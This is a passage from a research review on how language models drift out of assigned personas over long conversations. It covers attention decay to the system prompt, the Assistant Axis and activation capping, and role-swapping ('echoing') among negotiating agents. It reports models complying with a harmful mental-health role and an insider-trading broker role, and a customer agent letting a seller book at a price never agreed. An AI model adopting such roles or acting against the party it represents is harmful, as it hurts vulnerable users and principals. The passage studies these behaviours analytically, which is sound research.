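This weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Reani and colleagues call the erosion of the cold role "affective default lock-in" and argue that it limits people's ability to opt out of emotionally supportive chatbots. They are right about the direction, since every model warmed up against instructions. But the cold role kept between 72% and 85% of its distance from the default into the late turns, and part of the loss came from the default assistant moving toward the cold role. On average, a user who wanted an impersonal adviser would still have had one after a hundred turns.

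### Stronger convergence in some domains

Both roles moved towards the default more strongly in the serious domains than in entertainment, although the pattern differs between the roles. The table gives the estimated change in $D$ over 100 turns, pooled across the three models.

| Domain | Sarcastic role | Cold role |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | −1.02 | −0.60 |
| Finance | −2.45 | −0.61 |
| Medicine | −1.96 | −0.92 |
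| Mental health | −1.61 | −1.29 |

Sarcasm faded most in conversations about finance and least in those about entertainment. Coldness faded most in conversations about mental health, and no faster in those about finance than in those about entertainment.

Reani and colleagues also report a simpler comparison that groups finance, medicine and mental health as high-stakes domains. The sarcastic distance fell by 0.67 in entertainment and 1.55 in the high-stakes domains, and the cold distance fell by 0.29 and 0.62. These changes are in the same direction as those in the table, but they are too small to fit the results for the individual models. The four sarcastic entries in the table average −1.76, close to the −1.75 average of the estimates for the three models, so the table is the better guide to how large the effects were.

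The researchers suggest that the pull towards warmth is strongest where providers are likely to see the most risk. That fits the cold role in mental health and medicine, but it fits the sarcastic role less well, because that role's return to the default was weakest in mental health, the most sensitive of the three serious domains. The scripts also differ in more than their stakes. A person describing grief or panic gives a model a reason to be kind in every message, while someone asking about a film does not. The default itself can also shift in therapy-like conversations, so some of the convergence in mental health may again come from a change in the baseline.

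### A harmful role, tested with one message

Reani and colleagues separately tested a fourth role, in which they told models to give deliberately unethical, misleading and psychologically harmful help. They sent each model a single high-risk message from a user with a mental-health problem and repeated the trial 100 times.

- DeepSeek-V3 returned blocks or errors from the service in all 100 trials, so the model may never have produced a reply.
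- GPT-4o-mini refused, or overrode the role and gave safe content, in all 100.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the harmful role in all 100.

The test has no later turns, so it measures whether a model adopts the role, not whether it later drifts from the role. Repeating one message a hundred times shows that each outcome was consistent for that message, but gives little evidence about other messages.

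Gemini, the model that accepted the harmful role, was also the one that stayed sarcastic. The same training that makes a model refuse cruelty may also make it less rude as a conversation goes on, but three models are far too few to establish this. Gemini's willingness to play a cruel adviser is also not a good reason to use it as an opponent.

### Users who never react

In both studies the user's lines were fixed before the model wrote anything, so the scripted user asks the next question about a pension even after the consultant mocks them. A real person would object, mock back or leave.

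The scripted user could not react to the model's replies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues accepted this limitation to keep the sarcastic run and the baseline matched. If the user could react, the two would soon be different conversations. They add that earlier studies of drift, which had two models talk to each other, did not separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of the partner.

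A fixed script makes the partner's influence the same in every run but does not remove it. Most of the scripted messages are civil requests for help, so even with a matched baseline, a model copying a polite user looks the same as one returning to its trained behavior. A script with a rude user would help distinguish the two, because if the sarcastic consultant still mellowed, copying could not be the reason.

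The scripts also put no pressure on the model to abandon its role. Nobody in them pleads with the consultant to be nicer, offers a cold adviser a reason to relent, or gains anything if the model drops the role. They therefore cannot test how well a role holds up against a party that wants it to fail.

### How far to trust the judges

Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against 250 ratings by one team member. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether a reply was a refusal. On fidelity, the judge's rating was within one point of the human's 94% of the time and matched it exactly 64% of the time. Agreement was only moderate on questions about the character and barely better than chance on the quality of general answers. The findings on refusals and wording are therefore the most reliable.

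In the sarcasm study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the users' lines, was one of the three models tested, and was also the judge. Reani and colleagues compared its scores with those of five human raters on 36 replies. The correlation was 0.88 or higher for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness and empathy, but only 0.54 for human-likeness, where its scores differed from the human average by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Human-likeness makes up half of the cold role's distance, so the change in empathic language, where the average error was 0.4, is better evidence that the cold role warmed up.

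The judge did not see the role prompt or the rest of the conversation, but it did see three human-rated examples, chosen to match the reply's role, domain and phase of the conversation. These examples probably did not cause the measured decline in sarcasm. They could have biased the judge towards finding one if the late sarcastic examples were milder than the early ones. But the 36 examples include only three for each role and domain, one each from the early, middle and late phases, and a caption in the paper suggests that the judge saw all three. If so, the examples were the same at turn 5 and turn 95 and cannot have created a trend. The stability of Gemini's sarcasm under the same judge is also evidence against that explanation.

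### Whether the role prompt stayed in view

Apart from the effects of training, a model can lose its role because software removes the instructions that assigned it. Models accept a limited amount of text, called the context window, and software that handles long conversations often drops the oldest messages to make room. It may drop the system prompt containing the role along with them.

In the character study, the character descriptions never fell outside the context window. The longest dialogue took up 110,000 tokens on a model that accepts 262,000, and the other models also had room to spare. The characters faded anyway, perhaps because the growing transcript diluted the effect of the prompt, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest.

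The matter is less certain for the sarcastic and cold roles. Reani and colleagues report that each conversation began with the system prompt and that they used a "sliding-window" method to manage long conversations. They do not give the size of the window or state whether it always kept the prompt.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an accident involving "Paul", a personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One day the agent answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. The software had been sending the role prompt only when a session began, so on later turns the model received the transcript without the prompt.

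Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in an agent assigned the role of Paul. Without the role prompt, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions by speaking of Paul in the third person, not recognising the channel it was using, or leaking a code meant for automated check-ins. A single automated check-in could trigger the failure. With the prompt on every turn, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions. It also kept playing Paul in all 20 sessions where the prompt was removed just after a conversation rich in Paul's character.

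If something similar happened in the sarcasm study, each conversation would change suddenly instead of fading gradually. If the change came at different turns in different conversations, the average over a hundred of them would still look like a smooth decline. Gemini's steadiness would not rule this out, because Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about a million tokens, far more than the other two models. A window set by each model's capacity could have kept Gemini's prompt and lost theirs.

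The cold role makes this less likely. GPT-4o-mini kept about 81% of its cold distance and Gemini about 85%, which is hard to explain if only one of them still had its instructions. Fraile Navarro's result leaves another explanation open, since a transcript full of cold replies might sustain the role by itself for a while. The prompt probably stayed in view, but a replication should record whether it did.

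### Older models and a narrow measure

All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long programming sessions, tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found that drift persists across model families. Some models changed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed. But these models had no hostile role to lose and were drifting away from the assistant's usual manner, so the benchmark shows only that session length still matters. Whether a 2026 model would stay sarcastic for a hundred turns is an open question.

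Neither study measured whether a role kept pursuing a hostile aim. The sarcastic consultant's aim was always to help the user with sound advice, so when GPT-4o-mini lost 61% of its distance from the default, it only became less rude. The character study went a little further, since its personality test touches on how a character sees the world, and a refusal is at least a decision about what to do. But no character in it was trying to gain something at the user's expense.

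If a model playing a bargainer softened its tone in the same way, it might or might not still defend its price. To find out, the experiment would have to give the model something to win and record whether it won.

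## Why a role weakens: fading attention to the prompt and the pull of the assistant persona

The characters in the hundred-round study weakened even though their descriptions stayed in the context window throughout. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that as the transcript grows, the role prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention and so has less influence. The other is that post-training has made the assistant persona so much more probable than other characters that a model playing anyone else tends to slip back into it.

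### What each account predicts

Both accounts predict that a model will drift from its role towards the default assistant, so observing that drift cannot distinguish between them. If the prompt lost all its influence, the model would have no role, and it would then usually behave as the assistant.

A simplified formula shows where the accounts differ. Suppose that a reply's score for some quality, such as rudeness, is a mixture of what the role calls for and what the default would produce:

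$$Y_t = w_t R + (1 - w_t) A$$

Here $R$ is the score that fits the role, $A$ is the default's score, and $w_t$, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the role in round $t$. The distance to default is $w_t\,|R - A|$. If only attention to the prompt changes, $w_t$ should fall at about the same rate for every role. A savage critic and a slightly gruff shopkeeper would lose the same share of their distance from the default, and the critic would lose more points only because it started farther away. If training also pulls the model back toward the assistant persona, $w_t$ should fall faster for the critic. The formula leaves out the other party, whose messages also affect the reply.

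| | Fading attention | Trained pull |
|---|---|---|
| Which roles weaken | All, by a similar share | Mostly those least like an assistant |
| What replaces the role | Whatever the rest of the text suggests: the default, or the partner's manner | The default |
| What speeds up the change | A longer transcript | Requests of the kind assistants usually get |
| What should restore the role | More attention to the prompt | Retraining, or changing the activations that represent the assistant |

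The pull of the assistant persona does not by itself explain why a role weakens during a conversation. The model's weights stay fixed, so the pull from training is as strong in round 100 as in round 1. A constant pull can explain why a villain is mild from the start, but not why he gets milder. One possible cause is feedback through the transcript. Each softened reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a small early lapse could lead to larger ones. Fading attention to the prompt is another possible cause, and it can operate alongside the pull of the persona.

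### Testing whether a prompt still holds

The case for fading attention starts with *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In this study, two copies of one chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. One played the user and opened with a stock question, for example about celebrity culture, and the other was the agent under test.

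The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question, and had the agent answer from that point. If the agent's prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. If the prompt told the agent to be joyful, the probe asked about the agent's most disappointing experience, and a program measured how positive the answer sounded. Every prompt had a scoring function that returned a number from 0 to 1, so no LLM judge was needed.

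The benchmark has 100 prompts in five groups: ways of answering multiple-choice questions, characters, answer formats, facts to remember, and languages. Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA-2-chat-70B, an open Meta model from 2023, followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better but still lost about 10% of its stability.

This evidence is useful because hardly any of it concerns hostility. Models aren't trained to avoid French, so if an instruction to speak French weakens within eight rounds, training against the role cannot be the whole explanation. The pull of the assistant persona could still contribute, since the default assistant would also answer English questions in English.

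The agent also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen. An agent told to speak French could end up sounding joyful because its partner did. This is consistent with fading attention to the prompt, since the partner's messages make up a growing part of the text, but a trained pull towards the assistant persona would not lead us to expect it.

### How attention to the prompt changes

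Each time one of these networks produces a token, it combines information from all the earlier tokens. Components called attention heads decide how much each earlier token counts. Every head gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the text is $t$ tokens long, and $|s|$ is the length of the prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would be $|s|/t$.

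Li and colleagues measured this share in twelve conversations with LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model from the same family. The share fell in steps, staying almost level while the agent was writing a reply and dropping sharply between replies, after a message from the other side. If attention had been spread evenly, the share would have declined smoothly no matter who was writing.

Their explanation is geometric. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The arrows for the prompt's tokens point in similar directions and fill a narrow cone. In a simplified network, each token the model writes is a blend of earlier ones, so its arrow stays in or near the cone. The other party's words can point elsewhere and widen it. Up to a constant factor, the original cone's share of the widened one is at most

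$$\epsilon^{\,d_2 - d_1}$$

where $d_1$ is the number of dimensions that the prompt's arrows span, $d_2$ is the number after the other party's words have joined them, and $\epsilon$, less than 1, is the tolerance for arrows slightly outside the cone. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each new dimension cuts the bound to a tenth. The proof drops several parts of a real network and compares the sizes of cones, which only stand in for attention weights. It makes the steps plausible without showing that they arise this way.

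If the explanation is right, a model playing a villain could deliver a long monologue without drifting from the role, but would drift somewhat each time the hero answered. Li and colleagues did not test behaviour in this way.

The attention evidence is also thin. It comes from one head, the eleventh in the 24th layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift was measured in the 70-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues say they observed drift and falling attention together and only hypothesise that one contributes to the other.

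They also compared LLaMA-2-7B before and after training on human feedback, and found that the trained version gave its system prompt more attention. Post-training may therefore make a model more likely to follow a prompt that assigns a hostile role, while also building the polite default that the role has to displace.

### Split-softmax

If a model pays too little attention to its prompt, one remedy is to raise that attention directly. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this while the model is running, with no retraining. After a head has computed its weights, the method rescales them:

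$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

The prompt's total share of attention becomes $\pi(t)^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and the weights still add up to 1. Smaller values of $k$ give a stronger effect, and $k = 1$ changes nothing. At $k = 0.5$, a prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%, and the weight on each non-prompt token falls by about a sixth. A prompt that had 25% gets 50%, so the proportional increase is larger when the prompt has faded more.

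Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives on LLaMA-2-chat-70B, using one prompt from each of the five groups. System prompt repetition inserts the prompt again before some or all of the user's messages. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared how well each kept the model following the prompt for the same loss of accuracy. Split-softmax did as well as the others or better.

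The best method changed over the conversation, from split-softmax in the early rounds to repetition in the later ones. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later, perhaps because it can only amplify whatever difference the prompt still makes.

The success of split-softmax is weaker evidence that fading attention causes drift than it may seem, because forcing a model to weigh its instructions more heavily would probably make it follow them more closely whatever caused the drift.

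### What later studies add

Lu and colleagues later summarised the 2024 result as drift "due to" attention decay, a stronger claim than Li and colleagues had made. The drift itself has held up well, and the hundred-round character study found it in newer models.

Other findings are harder to explain by a shrinking share of attention to the prompt. Practical requests weakened the characters more than interviews of equal length did. The agent "Paul" could keep his role without any prompt when the transcript was already full of his character. A role prompt therefore seems to matter most when the rest of the text gives little sign of who is speaking.

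### Building the Assistant Axis

To test for a trained pull, researchers need some way to locate the default and measure a model's distance from it. Lu and colleagues did this for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in these steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each, and wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. One question asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work.
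2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers dropped the replies that an LLM judge found did not play the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over the words of its replies, at a layer halfway through the network. The result is a role vector, a list of numbers that stands for how the model represents that character.
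4. They did the same for the default, using the same questions with no system prompt or with one that told the model to respond as itself.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played role vectors from the default's average. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

In symbols, with $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ for the default's average activations and $\bar h_r$ for the vector of role $r$ among $N$ roles:

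$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \bar h_r$$

The direction along which the characters differed most runs from ghosts and bards to reviewers. It was close to $v$, with a similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean identical directions. The default assistant lay 3% of the way in from one end of the range along this direction, compared with 27% to 50% along the next nine directions. The roles also fell in almost the same order along the main direction in all three models.

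This line seems to exist before post-training. The main lines of variation in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training, were nearly the same as in the post-trained model. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete the sentence "My job is to", the models more often wrote as therapists and consultants. They also used more words such as friendly, kind and helpful when asked to describe themselves. The assistant persona apparently draws on agreeable professionals in the training text, and post-training places the model among them.

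### Where conversations fall on the axis

To track a conversation, the researchers averaged the activations over each model reply and projected the result onto the axis, which gives a single number that is higher the closer the reply is to the Assistant end. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Another model played the user, and the model under test was given no role. Coding and writing help kept all three models in the Assistant's usual range. Conversations about emotional troubles and philosophical conversations about AI moved them far outside it.

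The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies tended to be near the Assistant end after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and further away after demands that the model reflect on itself, emotional confessions, and requests for a particular literary voice.

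This suggests that a model's position on the axis depends much more on what the other party has just asked for than on gradual drift. It also offers a simple reason why practical requests weakened the characters faster than interviews did. Messages such as a request for a four-day itinerary bring out the assistant persona, whatever role the model has been given. If so, a user should be able to undo much of the change within a turn or two by changing the subject.

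### Steering and capping

Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while a model writes. Lu and colleagues tested it on 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to become the character, like the judge who claimed to be the gavel. With stronger steering, models wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, so steering away from the assistant does not by itself produce a competent opponent.

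Steering towards the Assistant end made models more resistant to jailbreaks that work by assigning a harmful character. Adding the same push to every reply can damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a conditional version, activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is its projection onto the axis, and $\tau$ is a floor. For example, if $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds $6v$ and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is already above 10, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set the floor near the default's typical value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following,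 knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

A floor of this kind would be a mistake for an assigned opponent. When Qwen played a criminal character with capping switched on, it accepted the role and kept the character's name, but it steered the user's requests towards legal alternatives or refused them. A ceiling would instead keep a model from coming too close to the assistant persona. The paper mentions this variant but doesn't test whether it keeps a model acting as a villain.

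### Long coding sessions that move models off the default

If the default assistant persona had a strong pull, hours of ordinary programming help should leave a model firmly in it. *ContextEcho* tests this with 57 real coding sessions from 29 donors, the longest with 2,484 user turns. Like the character study, it puts test questions to copies of a session cut off at chosen points. The questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and whether the model ever tired of helping with bugs.

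An LLM judge gave 3 points to an answer that disclaimed personal preferences, as a typical assistant's does, and 0 to one that committed to a personal preference. For comparison, the same model also answered after meaningless filler with the same length and layout as the real session. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

In the main comparison, which used one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 between their scores after filler and after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost no gap, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it may have had little assistant-like reserve to lose. The session came from a Claude model, so other companies' models could have been picking up Claude's manner from the transcript.

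Transcript length mattered less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the agent's work, while Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none after 5 steps and 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly later. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary to make room, changing by an average of only −0.03 over 169 compactions.

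Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real session, so the change seems to come from reading this type of material, regardless of its particular history.

The size of the effect is uncertain. On Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the sessions ranged from +0.17 with a Claude judge to −0.12 with a GPT judge, and the consensus of five judges was 0.04. The ranking of models was more stable. Counts of hedging and expressive phrases, which need no judge, showed the same shift in the main session. In tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Newer models therefore differ from one another at least as much as older ones.

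The Assistant Axis paper found that coding kept models near the Assistant end, while *ContextEcho* found that it changed their manner, but the two tested different things. The first looked at replies to coding requests, and the second interrupted the coding to ask about the model's tastes. Personal questions are among the messages that draw models away from the Assistant end, and a long informal session may make that easier. The change in *ContextEcho* was also shallow, affecting the models' tone and professed preferences while they continued to identify themselves as AI.

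In the benchmark, steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis after a long session moved its projection back towards the Assistant end, but the judge's scores fell slightly. The steering was at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed several layers at once for capping to work. Still, a reply's position on the axis is not a complete measure of how assistant-like it is.

### The re-anchoring exchange

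In *ContextEcho*, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens reversed the change in nearly all the models. One message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, another shows the expected output format, and a ready-made acknowledgement follows each. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without the exchange and 2.91 with it. Exchanges with the same structure but irrelevant content, such as unit conversions, gave scores between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the gain comes from any orderly interruption.

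The result is less impressive than its score makes it look, because the reminder nearly gives the model the answer that the judge rewards. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will naturally decline to name a favourite language.

Recent text seems to count for more than the opening instructions, which is roughly what fading attention predicts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 when the reminder came as an exchange just before the question and 2.57 when it was in the system prompt. Three other Claude models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Tests of reminders can show whether the same placement also keeps a model in a hostile role.

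### How well the predictions hold

Fading attention would explain why ordinary instructions weaken too. Models told to reply in French stopped doing so, and models playing sitcom characters drifted out of their roles, as did those playing murderous computers. It also fits the finding that a prompt is more effective when it is repeated or when a reminder appears close to the question. But it doesn't easily explain why some models changed within a few steps, or why equally long conversations had quite different effects depending on what the user asked.

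The fading-attention account also predicts that all roles lose a similar share, which fits the data poorly. GPT-4o-mini lost most of its sarcasm but kept most of its coldness over the same scripts, although both roles began at about the same distance from the default. A uniform fall in $w_t$ cannot produce that difference. A trained pull against rudeness can, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern and kept nearly all its sarcasm, so the pull would have to differ between models. That is plausible, since companies train their models differently, but an explanation that allows a different pull for every model is hard to refute.

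The evidence that hostile roles suffer most is stronger for the start of a conversation than for later turns. Models play immoral characters worse than other characters even when answering a single question, but the character study did not test whether they also drift out of these roles faster.

The axis also suggests that a role may weaken because of its distance from the assistant rather than its hostility. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, so a pull along the axis should weaken both at a similar rate. An angel turning into a courteous helper would just be harder to notice.

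In Llama, the traits furthest from the default assistant persona included petty, sarcastic and flippant, and the nearest included patient, diplomatic and strategic. On this evidence, a pull towards the assistant should soften a bargainer's manner without making it bad at bargaining. But generous and supportive are also among the nearest traits, and a generous seller bargains poorly. Experiments with prices and payoffs can show which tendency is stronger.

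The evidence doesn't yet settle how these accounts relate. The best-supported conclusion is that the default assistant persona strongly influences what a weakening role drifts toward, and the other party's messages strongly influence when it drifts. It is still unclear how much of the rest comes from falling attention to the prompt, because direct measurements cover so little.

### A criminal role tracked along the axis

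A case study by Lu and colleagues tracks Qwen 3 32B turn by turn after the user's first message told it to be an information broker who deals in insider trading. The model's position immediately moved far from the Assistant end, and it complied with unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story, pushed the position further away. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back.

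After enough explanations, Qwen's replies were within the Assistant's normal range. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor".

The role strengthened when the user asked about it and weakened when the user asked for ordinary help. If only length mattered, the broker's first instruction should have lost influence steadily as the transcript grew. But this is a single conversation with one model, and there was no matching run in which the user kept talking to the broker about himself, which would have shown whether the role could last. The role also came in a user message, which a model may treat differently from a system prompt.

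The broker was on the user's side throughout. He broke the law for the user and never had to refuse them a better price, so his return to the assistant range is weak evidence of how long a model would keep working against the person it is talking to.

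## Two models in conversation: copying the partner and settling into shared patterns

A scripted user sends the same next message whatever the model replies. When two models talk, each reply becomes part of the text that the other continues, so a lapse by one can lead the other to lapse too. No person is present to object, either. If a hotel guest suddenly said how much the hotel looked forward to welcoming him, a human clerk would be puzzled, but a model playing the clerk usually continues the conversation.

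### Buyers and sellers in the Echoing study

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce measured how often agents swap sides in this way. They paired a customer agent with a seller agent in three kinds of sale: hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. The customer had 22 versions, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with some models run at several reasoning settings. The seller was GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gave 66 pairings, and the researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations. They also ran a medical consultation between a doctor and a patient, which involves no sale.

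Each agent had private tools. The hotel agent could look up its rooms and make a booking, the customer agent could store and compare offers, and either could end the conversation. A conversation stopped when the parties finished their business or when each had taken 12 turns.

In the published hotel prompts, the customer wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gains 1 point for every dollar below that price, loses 1 point for every dollar above it, and gains 3 points for each extra, such as breakfast or late checkout. The hotel earns 0.1 points per dollar of profit, 1 point for each extra it sells, and 10 points for completing a booking.

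Under these scores, the two sides are much less opposed than the words "buyer" and "seller" suggest. If the hotel adds late checkout for $2, the customer gains 3 points and loses 2. The hotel also gains if the late checkout costs it less than $12. Completing a booking is worth as much to the hotel as $100 of profit, so an agent that cuts its price to save a deal may be following its instructions. The researchers also told both agents to be friendly. A pleasant hotel agent that gives a discount is therefore weak evidence of reversion to the assistant default, while echoing has clearer signs.

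### How the judge detects echoing

GPT-4o read each completed conversation and reported whether either agent had stepped out of its role, which one, and in which message it first happened. Its instructions described both roles and gave examples of lapses, such as a customer who says "We have availability" or confirms a booking on the hotel's behalf.

Human raters, all AI researchers, labelled a sample of conversations without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with it 91.1% of the time. The paper gives the sample size as 150, but the published percentages fit 90, with 30 conversations from each kind of sale. If the sample was 90, the raters confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 conversations that GPT-4o had flagged and found it in 2 of the 45 that GPT-4o had not.

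On the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% as echoing, while three other judge models flagged between 38.3% and 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that their published rates may be too low. But correcting GPT-4o's 28.0% for the errors that human raters found gives about 27%, so GPT-4o's count is probably about right and the other judges probably flagged too many.

### Echoing rates

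The echoing rate ran from about 5% to 70%, depending on which model played the customer. The table gives the range across the three kinds of sale, or the average where only that was reported.

| Customer's model | Sales | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 30% |
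| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% | none |

GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had one of the lowest echoing rates, but the two Llama models did nearly as well in the sales setting, although they were older and one has only 8 billion parameters. General ability therefore does not predict echoing well. Shekkizhar and colleagues think training data and post-training matter more than scale. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of any model in the medical consultation, so a low rate in one setting does not guarantee a low rate in another.

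Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, did very little to reduce echoing. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and non-reasoning models in 37.7%. The rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort were 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%. These groups contain different models, but switching reasoning on or off within the same model made little difference either.

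The researchers also read the models' reasoning where it was available, and in hardly any of it did the agent check which side it was on. One Gemini 2.5 Pro customer, with its booking just confirmed, reasoned that "the user" would not care about its score, as though the hotel were someone it had been helping. The researchers warn that such reasoning may rationalise a reply the model would have written anyway, so it is only suggestive about causes.

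### Lapses near the close of a deal

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that it became more likely as conversations went on, and they suggest that attention to the role prompt may decay.

The timing has another possible explanation. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so the customer typically slipped about two turns before the end, when the parties were settling the deal. At that point a seller can still confirm the booking, give details and offer more help, but a customer has almost nothing left to say except thank you, and the model playing the customer must still write another message.

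In one published example of this, a Gemini 2.5 Pro customer bargained the hotel down to $140 with breakfast and late checkout. The hotel confirmed the reservation for a Mr. Smith, and the customer repeated the confirmation almost word for word, adding that it looked forward to welcoming him to the Business Center Hotel. The medical results also fit this explanation, since a consultation has no purchase to confirm and most models never echoed there. The few lapses by GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 do not fit, because they came early, around turns 3 and 4. An experiment that kept the deal open for twice as long could show whether lapses depend on the length of the conversation or on reaching its final stage.

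### What an echo costs

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that completion rates hide echoing, citing the 93.2% of runs that ended in a completed transaction. They are right that a booked room doesn't show whether an agent was still speaking for the guest. But the 93.2% covers all runs, and they looked for echoing only in the completed ones. The figure is therefore not the completion rate for conversations in which an agent echoed, and the rate of echoing in failed runs is unknown.

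The echo did much more harm in some of their examples than in others. In one hotel conversation, the hotel offered late checkout for another $20, raising the price from $140 to $160, and asked whether to proceed. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether the hotel would like to finalise the booking. The hotel then booked the room at $160, although the customer had never agreed to the price. Under the published scoring, the customer lost 20 points for an extra worth 3.

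In a car sale, a dealer asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted at once, so the switch in roles saved the buyer $1,000. Mr. Smith's agent lost nothing because it had finished bargaining before it switched roles.

The echoing rate thus measures how often an agent loses its role's voice and point of view, not how often it stops pursuing its aim. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of deals varied widely within a single set-up, but they do not compare deals with and without echoing, which is the comparison a company sending out a buying agent would want most.

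### Service habits or confusion about the speaker

Customers echoed more than sellers in all three kinds of sale. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that post-training is responsible. Developers train chat models to act as assistants, booking agents and support staff, with a person as the customer. A model told to play the customer may return to the role it was trained for. On this account, customers that echo are mostly reverting to their default behavior, which is close to the seller's.

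Some of the wording supports this. "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" is a stock assistant line that a model could write without copying anyone. The industrial sales also produced the least echoing for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because a company's purchasing agent is a professional role and closer to the models' usual one.

Other lapses look more like confusion about who is speaking. An assistant with no role would have no reason to welcome anyone to the Business Center Hotel, so that line must have come from the partner's side of the conversation. In one of the industrial sales, OpenAI's o3 was meant to buy battery cells. When the supplier could not find them in its catalogue, o3 wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, with delivery in 25 days. An ordinary assistant might have helped find another supplier, but it would probably not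 have acted as the supplier itself.

The medical consultation counts against the idea that service habit alone makes models slip out of their roles. A patient is as much a consumer as a hotel guest, so models should have slipped out of the patient role just as readily, but they mostly stayed in it. In the published example of a patient who did slip, Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted its own blood-sugar readings, which both a doctor and an ordinary assistant would do.

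The design also exaggerates the difference between customers and sellers to some extent:

- The 22 customers included Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst echoer, while the researchers describe all three of their sellers as low-echoing models.
- The published judge instructions for hotel bookings contain a list of typical lapses by customers and no such list for hotel staff.
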